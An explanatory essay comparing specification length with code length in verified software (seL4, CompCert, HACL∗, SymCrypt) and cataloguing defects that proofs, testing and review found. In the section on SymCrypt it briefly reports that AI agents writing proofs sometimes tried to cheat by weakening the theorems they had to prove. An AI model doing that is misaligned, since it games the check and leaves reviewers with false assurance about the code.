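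A reader still has to check what "allows" means. The right to write to a page of memory allows changes to that page. Less obviously, the right to send messages allows a change to another thread's state, because sending a message to a thread that is waiting for one switches it from blocked to running. The formal definition of integrity has to cover the effects of each right, and a mistake in that definition could permit a change that nobody intended.

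Proving authority confinement and integrity took 7.4 person-months. The team estimates that working directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long. This is some evidence that the abstract specification is easier to work with than the code, although the comparison relies on an estimate and concerns proving theorems rather than reading.

Confidentiality means that a program can't learn information it has no right to read. Reading leaves no trace in the state, so the theorem has to compare two runs rather than describe one. The policy divides the system into partitions and determines which may send information to which. The two runs start in states that look the same to a partition P, and also to the currently running partition if it may send information to P. Everything else can differ, including the secrets of other partitions. After one step in each run, the states must still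 look the same to P.

The open choices in the abstract specification were an obstacle to this proof. Suppose a specification lets the kernel set a public variable to either 0 or 1. A program that sets it to 0 when a secret is 1, and to 1 when the secret is 0, refines the specification and reveals the secret. The team therefore had to remove every choice whose outcome a partition could observe, including the free choice of the next thread. The work had three parts:

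- 1.8 person-months to make the scheduler rotate through the partitions in a fixed order;
- 18.5 person-months to make the specification deterministic and repair the existing proofs;
- 20.4 person-months for the confidentiality proofs.

They also kept the looser specification for proofs that don't need the extra detail. The five-line scheduler specification was precise enough to prove functional correctness but too vague to prove confidentiality, which is one way a shorter specification can be worse.

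The proofs also revealed ways for information to pass between partitions. A general-purpose kernel has good reasons to let programs affect one another, so these were not errors in the code. But some of them at first surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years, which counts strongly against relying on reading alone.

To close these channels, the theorems impose conditions on how people set up the system. Anyone auditing a product built on seL4 has to check them:

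- The initial state conforms to the policy.
- The thread in question has no right to control objects under another label, and no label can pass capabilities to another.
- Devices cannot write directly to memory.
- For confidentiality, all interrupts except the timer's are off, so drivers have to keep asking their devices for news.
- For confidentiality, no partition can destroy a resource that it shares with another.

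Software can take over part of this checking. The team designed a program that reads a formal description of a system and either sets up the system to match or halts. As of 2014, they had proved its design correct but not yet its C code. Another theorem lets a tool work out the policy from the same description.

The confidentiality theorem for the C code fits on one line, but it assumes that the kernel's invariants hold in the initial state. A reader can normally skip invariants, but here they affect what the theorem means. If no state satisfied them, the theorem would be true of any kernel. The proof has to establish or preserve over 150 invariants across the layers, and it does not cover the boot code that creates the first state.

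Even when all its conditions are met, the theorem guarantees very little about timing, so one program may still learn something about another by measuring how long operations take. The security theorems also do not replace the functional specification, since a kernel that ignored every system call would satisfy integrity.

### Errors that the proof exposed

While proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one, the seL4 team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. The abstract specification has 4,900 lines, so it had about one change for every 16 lines. About half of the 500 changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof more convenient.

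The bugs in the algorithms were mainly missing checks on user input, side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation, and false assumptions about the state of the running kernel. Simple typos were also surprisingly common in the executable specification, even though the team had tested it fairly well.

The proof about the C code then found 144 defects in the implementation, after testing and use had found 16. It also led to 78 more changes to the two specifications. Of these, 44 made the proof easier and 34 added restrictions that users need to know about, such as the maximum size of address space identifiers. Unlike Bugrara's limit on byte arrays, these were real limits of the program, so someone who had read the earlier specifications would have believed that seL4 could do things it can't.

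In their 2009 paper, Klein and colleagues concede an imagined cynic's objection that the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. seL4 only partly meets De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's condition of independent origins, because the team developed the abstract specification alongside the Haskell prototype, "semi-independently" in the 2014 paper's words, and then revised both until they agreed.

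### What the proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code, boot code and cache management were correct. The assumption about the compiler had some practical importance. When the team later compiled seL4 with CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, the kernel at first crashed because the scripts for the linker, which assembles the final binary, had relied on the behavior of GCC, the usual compiler.

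The proof about the binary means that people no longer have to trust the compiler and linker. A tool translates the C code and the machine code into a common form, and two automatic solvers then check that each function in the binary correctly implements the C code. People have to trust this tool, the solvers and a formal definition of the ARM processor instead. Researchers have tested that definition extensively against real hardware. In 2014 the method covered all the functions in the original proof when the compiler used a modest level of optimisation, but only 214 of 266 functions at the usual, higher level.

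The rest of the 2009 list remained in 2014. The team also argued only informally that the kernel always has a consistent view of its own memory. Part of this list is code that somebody has to review in the ordinary way, which in 2009 was about 600 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code. With the abstract specification, that makes about 6,700 lines to read, compared with 9,300 for the whole kernel in C and assembly. The ratio is 0.72, not counting the security policy and its conditions.

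Attackers have tested how realistic the assumptions are. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a team of professional attackers had full control of a Linux system running on seL4 in an unmanned helicopter. They could not break out of it to affect the rest of the aircraft. Klein and colleagues say this doesn't prove security but suggests the scenario is realistic.

According to the seL4 project's page on its proofs, by late 2025 they covered versions of the kernel for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, though not every property was proved for every configuration. The verified code had grown to about 10,000 lines, and nobody had found a functional correctness defect in it since 2009. Small defects had turned up in every unverified area, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

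A functional correctness defect, however, is a difference between the code and its specification. The absence of such defects is good evidence that the proof is sound, but much weaker evidence that the specification describes what users want. To check the specification, the project still relies partly on tests, some of which run verified code to see whether the interface behaves as the developers intended. The project's page has no line count for the current abstract specification, so the ratio of 0.56 is for the 2009 kernel.

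## The language definitions behind CompCert's short theorem

The seL4 specification is long because it has to describe every operation of the kernel. Blazy's lecture slides on verified compilation (2023), by contrast, describe compilers as complicated programs with a "rather simple end-to-end specification". CompCert translates C programs into assembly code, the readable form of machine code, and comes with a correctness proof in Coq. Its correctness theorem fits in a few lines, but only because it refers to two much longer texts, a semantics of C and a semantics of the processor's instructions.

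### The theorem

The theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour, which means whether it finishes or runs forever, and what inputs and outputs it exchanges with the outside world. A program can also "go wrong" by doing something that has no defined meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. Write S ⇓ B if program S can run with behaviour B, and call S safe if it cannot go wrong. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), arrives at a condition that amounts to this:

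- For all S and C, if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B for every behaviour B.

In words, if the compiler succeeds in turning S into C, and S never does anything undefined, then C does only what the source language's semantics allow S to do. This is refinement, with the source program as the specification and the assembly code as the implementation. Leroy did not require the two programs to have the same behaviours, because the C language often leaves choices to the compiler, such as which part of an expression to evaluate first.

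The theorem gives no guarantee for an unsafe program, so users need separate evidence that their source code has no undefined behaviour. It also doesn't require the compiler to be useful. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejects every program satisfies it. A compiler that attached a C interpreter to each source program would satisfy it too, and an interpreter need not be much longer than a semantics of C. Much of CompCert's code is for making programs run faster than they would in an interpreter. In 2009 its output ran more than twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC, and on average 12% slower than code from GCC's second optimisation level.

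### Why nobody has to trust the intermediate languages

The 2009 version of CompCert translated source programs into assembly code in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. One of these, RTL, has simple instructions that use an unlimited number of temporary variables, which a later pass assigns to the processor's registers. Each language has its own semantics, and each pass has its own proof. These proofs combine into a single theorem about the source program and the assembly code.

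That theorem doesn't mention the intermediate languages, so a mistake in the semantics of one of them cannot make the theorem misleading. Suppose somebody swapped addition and subtraction in the definition of RTL. The proofs would succeed only if earlier passes turned C's plus into RTL's minus and later passes turned RTL's minus into the processor's add instruction. The compiler would be confusing to read, but its output would be correct.

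The compiler can therefore grow without its specification growing. The commented source code of version 3.16 (CompCert, 2025) lists 20 passes, including some optimisations that the 2009 version lacked. Each pass has its own code and proof, but the theorem still refers only to C and the assembly language.

Some of CompCert's code doesn't need a proof. The 2009 version assigned variables to registers using a heuristic written in unverified Caml. A small verified checker then stopped the compilation if two variables needed at the same time shared a location. A faulty heuristic could therefore make CompCert fail, but could not make it produce wrong code.

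### How long the two definitions are

The 2009 development had about 42,000 lines of Coq, without comments and blank lines. Leroy's percentages give the following approximate counts:

| Part | Share | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler algorithms | 14% | 5,900 |
| Semantics of all the languages | 10% | 4,200 |
| Proof | 76% | 31,900 |

A reviewer can skip most of the 4,200 lines of semantics and read only those for the source and target languages. The semantics of Clight, the large subset of C from which the proof started, took 1,100 lines. The eight intermediate languages took 300 to 600 lines each, or at least 2,400 in total, which leaves at most about 700 for PowerPC, the target processor. The source and target languages together therefore took at most about 1,800 lines, 0.3 times the length of the compiler's algorithms. The closest figure for seL4 is the 0.86 ratio of its specification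 to its Haskell prototype, since the prototype and the compiler's algorithms are both written in high-level functional languages.

The real ratio for CompCert is probably higher, though. Leroy counts another 10,000 lines of infrastructure shared by all the languages and passes, including the treatment of machine integers and memory. A reviewer needs the definitions in it but not the lemmas, and the published breakdown doesn't separate the two. If about 4,000 of these lines were definitions, the specification would be as long as the compiler. But someone who read the compiler instead would also need many of these definitions.

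The source language has also grown. The proof now starts from CompCert C, whose expressions, unlike Clight's, can change the value of a variable. *Module Csem*, the main file of the CompCert C semantics, has only about 600 lines, but it imports 15 other modules. The PowerPC semantics, in *Module Asm*, imports 13, ten of which *Module Csem* also imports. A reviewer who has worked through the C semantics therefore has much less left to learn for the PowerPC semantics. CompCert now supports five processor architectures, each with its own semantics, but users have to check only the semantics for the one they compile for.

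Shared definitions leave less to read, but the proof cannot expose an error that appears on both sides of the theorem. If the integer module made 2 + 2 equal 5, the semantics of C and PowerPC would both contain the error. Compiled programs would usually still add correctly, because the real processor does. But CompCert does some arithmetic at compile time, and there it would replace 2 + 2 with 5.

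### Judging one definition

In Csem, a single rule covers addition and most other binary operators. It amounts to "if the function sem_binary_operation gives the value v, the expression becomes v". To find out what happens when a sum is too large to store, a reviewer has to follow this function into the operators module and then into the integers module.

The C standard leaves the result of adding 1 to the largest signed 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, undefined. In CompCert's semantics, the result wraps round to −2,147,483,648. Other compilers use the freedom the standard gives them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, report that versions of GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler treated (x + 1) > x as always true, even though they also computed the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer.

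CompCert's choice is legitimate, but a reviewer has to know the standard to see why, and has to realise that a program proved correct under CompCert's definition may fail when compiled with GCC. If the semantics left undefined an operation that the standard defines, the theorem would not cover valid programs that use it. The worst case is a definition that contradicts the standard, because the compiler would then provably produce wrong code.

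Order of evaluation is harder to judge. If x starts at 0, the expression (x = 1) + (10 / x) is safe when evaluated from left to right but divides by zero from right to left. Csem therefore has an extra condition requiring every part of an expression to be safe in every permitted order. If that condition were missing, a reviewer could easily fail to notice. Yang and colleagues count 52 kinds of behaviour that the 1999 C standard, as with order of evaluation, leaves to the compiler, and 191 kinds of undefined behaviour.

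CompCert's developers have revised its rules for pointers. According to its release notes, a 2013 version corrected the treatment of pointers just past the end of an array, and a 2015 version modelled comparisons with the null pointer more carefully. The C standard may not settle what the rules should be, because programmers often depart from it. Cuoq (2011), in *CompCert gets a safe interpreter mode*, recalls a supposedly portable routine for copying memory that began by decrementing a pointer, which is undefined if the pointer is at the start of its block.

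### Errors that testers and reviewers found

Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that the first wrong result its tests found in CompCert came from the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The comparison is between signed numbers, so it should be true, but CompCert 1.6 made it false. This bug and five others like it were in unproved code in the front end, the part that reads C source code. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to C's implicit conversions between number types. The semantics then had to define those conversions, so removing unverified code made the specification longer. The specification grew again in 2021,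 when bit fields, which are parts of a machine word that C programs can use as separate variables, moved from an unverified step into the formal semantics.

Csmith also exposed an error in the model of the processor. CompCert had generated a PowerPC instruction with an offset of −44,432, but its 16-bit offset field cannot hold a number below −32,768. The semantics omitted this limit on the assumption that the assembler would reject offsets that were too large. As a result, the proof did not rule out the invalid instruction. The assembler did reject it, so no incorrect program resulted.

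About six CPU-years of testing with Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's optimising passes, although Csmith found bugs in those passes in every other compiler it tested. This is strong evidence for the proof, but weaker evidence for CompCert's semantics of C. Csmith deliberately avoided undefined behaviour, so it couldn't test whether CompCert separates defined from undefined behaviour correctly. At the time, it also didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

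Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything CompCert's correctness still depends on. They found no bugs in the verified parts. Most of the known errors were in the last stage, where unverified code prints the assembly code and expands "pseudo-instructions", single instructions in CompCert's model that stand for several real ones. For example, this stage printed the operands of some rarely used multiplication instructions in the wrong order. In the pseudo-instruction for copying a block of memory, a faulty test for whether two registers were the same led to wrong code on four architectures, with no warning from the assembler or linker.

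The semantics of the assembly language also had errors. Expanding a pseudo-instruction often overwrites spare registers, so the semantics has to list them. On three architectures these lists were incomplete. CompCert apparently produced no wrong code, because it happened not to keep anything important in the missing registers. But Monniaux and Boulmé describe a common optimisation, not saving the return address in functions that call no others, that would have produced wrong code on two of those architectures "though all proofs would go through". A reviewer could have found these omissions only by comparing the lists with the unverified expansion code in another file.

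Some remaining assumptions concern the code around a compiled program. The theorem covers a complete C program, from the start of its main function, but real programs call libraries that other compilers produced. Both sides must follow the same calling conventions, the rules for passing values between functions. Suppose a function receives a 32-bit number in a 64-bit register. If CompCert assumes that the upper half contains zeros and the other compiler leaves arbitrary bits there, the function may compute a wrong result. CompCert's semantics doesn't describe registers in this much detail, so its developers have to keep the conventions consistent by hand. The semantics also assumes that requests for memory always succeed, which could in theory justify removing a program's check for failure. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does this.

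Researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that anyone would exploit one by accident while proving a compiler correct. CompCert also depends on a tool that extracts an OCaml program from the Coq definitions, and on the OCaml compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that has led to wrong code, and they argue that researchers pay too much attention to extraction and not enough to systematically testing how CompCert prints and expands instructions.

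### A semantics that many proofs can share

The best defence of a long language definition is that people write it once and can use it for every program in the language. Blazy and Leroy (2009) note that static analysers, program logics and verified compilers all need a formal semantics. If several tools use the same semantics, more people have reason to find its mistakes than to find those in the specification of a single application.

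A semantics can also run as a program. Campbell's *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C* describes an executable version of CompCert's semantics, and since 2011 CompCert has included an interpreter based on its semantics of C. This interpreter exposed a fault in the new definition of bit fields. After a program wrote to a bit field in uninitialised memory, the semantics still treated the newly written bits as undefined.

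If a program has its own correctness proof, the combined theorem need not mention the semantics of C. When that proof shows that the program meets a specification under CompCert's C semantics, CompCert's theorem extends the result to the assembly code. C is then another intermediate language, and a reader has to check only the program's specification and the semantics of the processor, which can itself be a large specification.

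This works only if both proofs use the same definition of C, or somebody proves that their definitions agree. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of seL4, on why CompCert would not complete that kernel's chain of proof. He says that the two projects use different logics and that nobody can be certain they make the same assumptions about C. Even copying a definition can introduce differences. *Abstract syntax for x86 assembly language*, part of a research variant of CompCert, takes its x86 model from an earlier one in another proof assistant, but its developers translated it by hand and added instructions.

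### CompCert in aircraft and nuclear plants

In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had passed qualification for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. This was the first time that using a compiler counted towards the certification of critical avionics software. The project called the qualification a huge effort, so the proof was evidently not enough by itself to qualify the compiler.

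*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) explains how Framatome, a nuclear engineering company, deals with what CompCert's theorem leaves out. The company's TELEPERM XS platform runs protection systems that can shut down a reactor. Engineers draw diagrams of standard function blocks, a generator turns the diagrams into C, and CompCert compiles the C. The theorem doesn't cover the generator, so a second program checks every block and connection in the C code against the diagram. This checker shares no code with the generator, so the two are less likely to have the same fault. Framatome also avoids all CompCert extensions that lack a proof.

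The generated code copies many small data structures, so it depends on the unverified expansion of memory copies. Berard and Kreckel describe a new verified pass that first splits each copy into pieces that match the processor's instructions. The unverified code then only has to translate each kind of piece, much as Monniaux and Boulmé had recommended. Together with other improvements to memory copying, this made the routines that distribute input signals 1.64 times as fast on average in a test with 82 processors. Framatome has not yet added these changes to the product.

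Another nuclear project compares the finished executable with CompCert's internal assembly code to check that the assembler and linker introduced no errors. Berard and Kreckel expect verified translation to help most when engineers make small changes to an existing system, but they don't expect it to replace tests of the complete system.

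## Verified cryptography, where the gap is widest

Specifications of cryptographic algorithms are much shorter relative to their code than those of seL4 or CompCert, and several are less than a tenth as long as the code. These algorithms are primitives, which are basic operations such as encrypting a message, signing a document or computing a hash (a short fingerprint of a file). Protocols such as TLS, which protects web traffic, combine several primitives.

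Primitives suit short specifications partly because a public standard already defines what they compute. The US standard for the SHA-256 hash function gives every step in pseudocode, and any two programs that follow it must return the same 32 bytes for the same input. In *HACL∗*, Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) turned the 25 pages of this standard into fewer than 100 lines of F∗, a programming language designed for proofs. Their library, also called HACL∗, is verified C code, and Firefox uses some of it. The mathematics behind most primitives is also compact. The code is long mainly because it has to be fast and must not reveal secrets through its running time.

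### Multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19

Curve25519, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and Ed25519, a signature scheme, both do arithmetic on whole numbers below the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. To multiply two of these numbers, we take their ordinary product, divide it by p and keep the remainder. In F∗ this takes one line, "(e1 ∗ e2) % prime", because whole numbers in F∗ can be any size.

A processor's registers hold only 64 bits, so fast code splits each number into five pieces of 51 bits, called limbs:

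a = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄

Multiplying two such numbers gives 25 products of limbs. Some of these belong at position 2²⁵⁵ or higher, where the result has no limbs. But 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by p, so the code can multiply these products by 19 and add them lower down. For example, a₁b₄ belongs at position 2⁵¹ × 2²⁰⁴ = 2²⁵⁵, so it goes into the lowest limb:

r₀ = a₀b₀ + 19(a₁b₄ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂ + a₄b₁)

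Four similar formulas give the other limbs. r₀ can now be up to 109 bits long, so the code keeps its lowest 51 bits and carries the rest to r₁, then does the same for each limb up to r₄. It multiplies the overflow from r₄ by 19 and adds the result to r₀.

Carrying is slow, so programmers put it off. A 51-bit limb leaves 13 bits of a 64-bit word free, so the code can add two numbers limb by limb without carrying. After too many such additions, a later step overflows, so somebody has to track how large each limb can be at every point in the program. The code also can't carry only when a limb is full, because an attacker who measured the delay would learn something about the secret. Zinzindohoué and colleagues describe carry errors as the leading correctness flaw in the cryptographic code of OpenSSL, a widely used library.

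On a 32-bit processor, the usual layout is ten limbs averaging 25.5 bits, which requires new formulas and new limits, but the specification is still one line.

The code must also return each result in its standard form, as a number below p. Both 3 and p + 3 leave the remainder 3 when divided by p, so a program may use either while it calculates, but it must output 3. In 2014, Adam Langley reported that a popular C implementation of Curve25519 skipped a necessary reduction. The HACL∗ specification encodes only numbers below p, so a program with this fault would fail the proof. Random tests would be unlikely to find the fault if the other steps keep the result below 2²⁵⁵, since only 19 numbers below that limit need reducing. The proof also showed that one carry in the same C implementation was unnecessary, and removing it made the verified version about 2% faster.

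### Comparing two secrets

Even a simple comparison needs more complicated code when its running time must not depend on the data. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, along with new code for it. One function compares two arrays of 16-bit numbers. Its specification requires the result to be 255 if the arrays are equal and 0 if they are not.

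The obvious code for comparing two arrays would stop at the first difference, revealing its position. The actual code combines all the differences into one 16-bit number, subtracts 1 and shifts the result to the right. If the arrays are equal, subtracting 1 from 0 wraps round to a number whose bits are all ones, and the final result is 255. If they differ, the result should be 0. But the code shifted by 8 places instead of 16, so a combined difference of 257 became 256 and then 1. This function protects FrodoKEM, a key exchange method, against forged messages, and the error could make it return a value that depended on the secret. The faulty shift is much easier to miss than a mistake in the one-line specification.

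### Line counts for two libraries

Zinzindohoué and colleagues give the following sizes in lines. ChaCha20 encrypts data, and Poly1305 and HMAC authenticate messages.

| Algorithm | Specification | Code and proofs in F∗ | Generated C | Specification ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 96 | 622 | 313 | 0.31 |
| ChaCha20 | 70 | 691 | 243 | 0.29 |
| Poly1305 | 45 | 3,208 | 451 | 0.10 |
| Curve25519 | 73 | 1,901 | 798 | 0.09 |
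| Ed25519 | 148 | 7,219 | 2,479 | 0.06 |
| HMAC | 38 | 215 | 28 | 1.36 |

The ratio is lowest for the three algorithms that need arithmetic on large numbers. HMAC mostly calls a hash function, so there is nothing to optimise, and its specification is longer than its C code.

The C figures are somewhat inflated because the tool that generated the C copied shared arithmetic code into each algorithm that uses it. TweetNaCl, a library written to be as short as possible, is a better test of how much code these algorithms need. It implements Curve25519, Ed25519, Poly1305, the hash function SHA-512 and the cipher Salsa20 in 700 lines of C. The HACL∗ specifications of the same five take 456 lines, a ratio of 0.65, which is close to seL4's 0.56. TweetNaCl needs about 14 times as many processor cycles as HACL∗ for a Curve25519 key exchange, so most of the gap between specification and code in HACL∗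 comes from making the code fast, as the bound on checkable specifications suggests.

More recent figures come from Rust code in SymCrypt that was not generated from the proofs. ML-KEM is the main standard for key exchange that should withstand quantum computers, and ML-DSA is the corresponding standard for signatures. HKDF derives keys, and HPKE encrypts messages to a public key.

| Algorithm | Text of standard | Specification in Lean | Rust code | Proofs | Specification ÷ Rust |
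|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | 6,978 | 205 | 3,194 | 21,815 | 0.06 |
| SHA-3 | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 | 0.08 |
| ML-KEM | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 | 0.13 |
| ML-DSA | 4,192 | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 | 0.15 |
| FrodoKEM | 1,400 | 347 | 1,337 | 15,532 | 0.26 |
| HPKE | 4,810 | 502 | 1,082 | 6,116 | 0.46 |
| HMAC and HKDF | 1,406 | 195 | 371 | 1,025 | 0.53 |

A reviewer must read more than the specification column includes. ML-KEM uses SHA-3, so its reviewer needs both specifications. The reviewer must also read the theorems that connect the specification to the functions programmers call. The theorem for recovering a key with ML-KEM takes about 25 lines. It states that a successful result matches the standard, and that the function can fail only if an input has the wrong length or the machine runs out of memory. The theorem applies only if the key object is well formed, which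 the theorems about creating keys must establish.

Reviewers also have to compare the specification with the standard. To make this easier, Ho and colleagues copied the standard's pseudocode almost line by line, even where a shorter definition was available. They then proved that the copied algorithms have the mathematical properties the standard describes, and ran them on official test data. The team reports that specifying, writing and verifying another algorithm now takes an AI agent about a week, plus a few days of human review. That is not much review for code of this kind, though the reviewers were experts and the figure is an informal estimate.

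AI agents wrote most of the proofs and sometimes tried to cheat by weakening the statement they had to prove, so Ho and colleagues consider human review of the theorems essential. Mistakes in intermediate specifications are less of a problem. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a run in which an agent wrote a false intermediate specification and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample. People still had to trust 48 axioms in a library that the agent couldn't change.

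### One specification for many implementations

Cryptographic libraries often contain several versions of the same primitive. Libsodium, for example, has three versions of Curve25519. Amazon Web Services (2024) uses separate verified versions of Curve25519 and Ed25519 for different Arm and Intel processors. Each version adds code, but the definition of the correct result stays the same.

HACL∗ has a second implementation of ChaCha20 that processes several numbers at once. It has its own 100-line specification, but the team proved it equivalent to the original, so a reviewer can skip it. The original 70-line specification then covers 598 lines of C, and the ratio of specification to code falls from 0.29 to 0.12.

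Fiat-Crypto takes this further by generating the code. As *The Last Mile* (2019) explains, it produces verified C for elliptic-curve arithmetic from high-level descriptions in Coq. The prime and the processor's word size are parameters, so changing the prime, which is one constant in the specification, produces a new set of C functions. With a generator like this, the ratio of specification to code can become as small as we like, so it is a poor measure of how much work checking takes.

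Verifying code written for a particular processor also requires a definition of that processor's instructions. For SymCrypt, these definitions include 406 lines that people have to trust, more than the whole specification of ML-KEM, although several algorithms share them. Amazon's s2n-bignum library consists of assembly code with proofs in the proof assistant HOL Light. According to *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025), readers have to trust only HOL Light's core and the definition of the processor, not a compiler.

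A library can also be called verified without having a full functional specification. mlkem-native, the ML-KEM implementation that Amazon uses, combines C and assembly. Amazon Web Services (2026) lists 191 proofs that the library's C functions use memory and types safely, and 36 proofs that its assembly functions compute the right results. Kostic (2026) says the C proofs cover functional correctness only in some cases. A line ratio for mlkem-native would therefore not be comparable with SymCrypt's.

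### What these specifications leave out

The specifications in both tables describe the result of a calculation, not how long it takes. HACL∗ has a separate proof that its C code never branches on a secret or uses one as a memory address. To enforce this, the library gives secret numbers their own type, which doesn't allow ordinary comparisons. The proof covers some timing leaks, but not leaks through power consumption. Bhargavan (2026) acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that compilers can also undo the precaution by introducing branches. Ho and colleagues prove nothing about timing, and SymCrypt's developers test the compiled programs for leaks instead. Researchers have proved that the machine code itself follows the rules against timing leaks for parts of s2n-bignum. Like seL4's confidentiality theorem, this kind of proof compares two runs with different secrets.

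ML-KEM shows how weak a guarantee about running time can be. It draws numbers from 0 to 4,095 from a stream of random-looking data and keeps only those below 3,329, until it has enough. This is quick in practice because it keeps about four in five. Ho and colleagues proved that the process always stops, but their proof relies on the data repeating after an astronomically long period, so it sets no practical limit on how long a key exchange could take.

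Random numbers enter the specifications only as inputs. Curve25519 combines a secret number with a public point on a curve, so a program that gave every user the same secret number would still compute the correct point.

Callers can also misuse a correct function. AES-GCM encryption needs a nonce, a number that the caller must never use twice with the same key. The Rust library hpke-rs kept its nonce counter in 32 bits, so the counter silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The encryption function still gave the result the standard requires, but repeating a nonce can let an attacker forge messages.

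Functional correctness also does not show that an algorithm is secure. A broken cipher can have just as short a specification and an equally valid proof that the code implements it.

### Adding a definition of the attacker

A proof of security needs a precise definition of what an attacker can do and what counts as success. ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism, which means that the sender uses the recipient's public key to create a random secret and a ciphertext, and the recipient recovers the secret from the ciphertext. The usual definition of security, IND-CCA, is a game:

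1. The attacker receives the public key.
2. The attacker receives a ciphertext, together with either the secret inside it or an unrelated random string.
3. The attacker may ask the recipient to open any other ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses whether the string was the real secret.

The attacker's advantage measures how much better this guess is than chance. A reviewer has to check every rule. If the word "other" were missing from step 3, the attacker could always win by asking about the original ciphertext, so no mechanism could meet the definition. Without step 3, a mechanism could meet the definition and still fail against an attacker who sends forged ciphertexts and watches the response.

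Researchers have proved a bound on this advantage for a fast version of ML-KEM in Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) extends the result to the compiled assembly code by proving that Jasmin's compiler leaves the advantage unchanged. The bound depends on the chance that the recipient recovers the wrong secret, on how random the outputs of certain functions look, and on the difficulty of a problem called Hashed MLWE, which nobody has proved to be hard. The reader also has to work out how large the bound is, since a bound of 1 would guarantee nothing.

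The game's definition is short, and cryptographers can reuse it for every mechanism of this type, much as many proofs can share one semantics of C. But it does not replace the functional specification, because a secure mechanism that departed from the standard could not exchange keys with other people's software.

### From primitives to protocols

The SHA-3 standard describes a single calculation on a complete input. Programs often need to supply a long file piece by piece, so SymCrypt lets them add input and collect output in stages. To specify this interface, Ho and colleagues had to define a record of all bytes received and returned, and conditions that distinguish a library still receiving input from one already producing output. While proving the interface correct, they found that the code overwrote bytes it had just produced if a request for output began partway through a 64-bit word.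 SymCrypt's developers found the same error independently through testing.

A protocol has many more states. In TLS 1.3, a client and server agree on a version and a set of algorithms, exchange keys and prove their identities. The server can ask the client to start again with a different type of key, and they can resume an earlier session. For each state, the specification has to define the response to every message that might arrive, including the alerts that wrong ones should trigger. Some details exist only for compatibility. TLS 1.3's opening message still carries the version number of TLS 1.2 in the old version field, and lists elsewhere the versions the client supports.

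HPKE is far simpler than TLS, but it shows the effect on length. It mainly combines other primitives, and its standard allows many combinations. SymCrypt has 2.2 lines of Rust for each line of HPKE specification, compared with 7.6 for ML-KEM and 15.6 for AES-GCM. If we add the specifications and code of the primitives that HPKE uses in SymCrypt, the HPKE figure rises to about 6 (a specification-to-code ratio of 0.16), so the savings in length come mostly from the primitives.

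### Defects reported in 2025 and 2026

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 defects in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen, which Kobeissi calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. They include:

| Defect | Location |
|---|---|
| Different byte order on some platforms, which caused decryption failures in Signal | Unverified code |
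| Missing check on Curve25519 keys | Unverified code |
| Nonce counter that returns to zero | Unverified code |
| Two departures from the ML-DSA standard when checking signatures | Unverified code |
| Wrong rounding constant in ML-KEM | Specification |
| Missing conversion step in ML-KEM | Specification |
| Wrong definition of a multiplication instruction used by ML-DSA | Specification |
| Claim that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | Proof |

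Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's own company, explains the ML-KEM errors line by line. ML-KEM shortens its ciphertexts by rounding numbers to d bits. To restore a number y, the recipient multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs round by adding half the divisor before they divide, but the specification added 1,664, the correct constant for shortening. For d = 1 and y = 1, the specification gave 2,496 instead of 1,665. It was wrong for every input at four of the five values of d. Symbolic Software claims this for all five, but at d = 11 the specification was correct for 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

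The missing step converts a product of polynomials back from a special form that makes them easier to multiply. ML-KEM has to do this before adding anything to the product. The specification left the step out in one place, although a similar line just above included it.

In both cases the Rust code was correct, so a proof that it met the specification should have failed. But the build settings made F∗ accept the relevant modules without checking them, so the errors are a failure of the first premise, that accepted proofs are reliable. They also count against the third premise, that short texts are easy to audit. Both errors had been in the public specification for about 18 months, since August 2024, though we don't know how many people had read it. Running the specification on official test data would probably have exposed the missing conversion immediately, because the omission changed almost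 every ciphertext.

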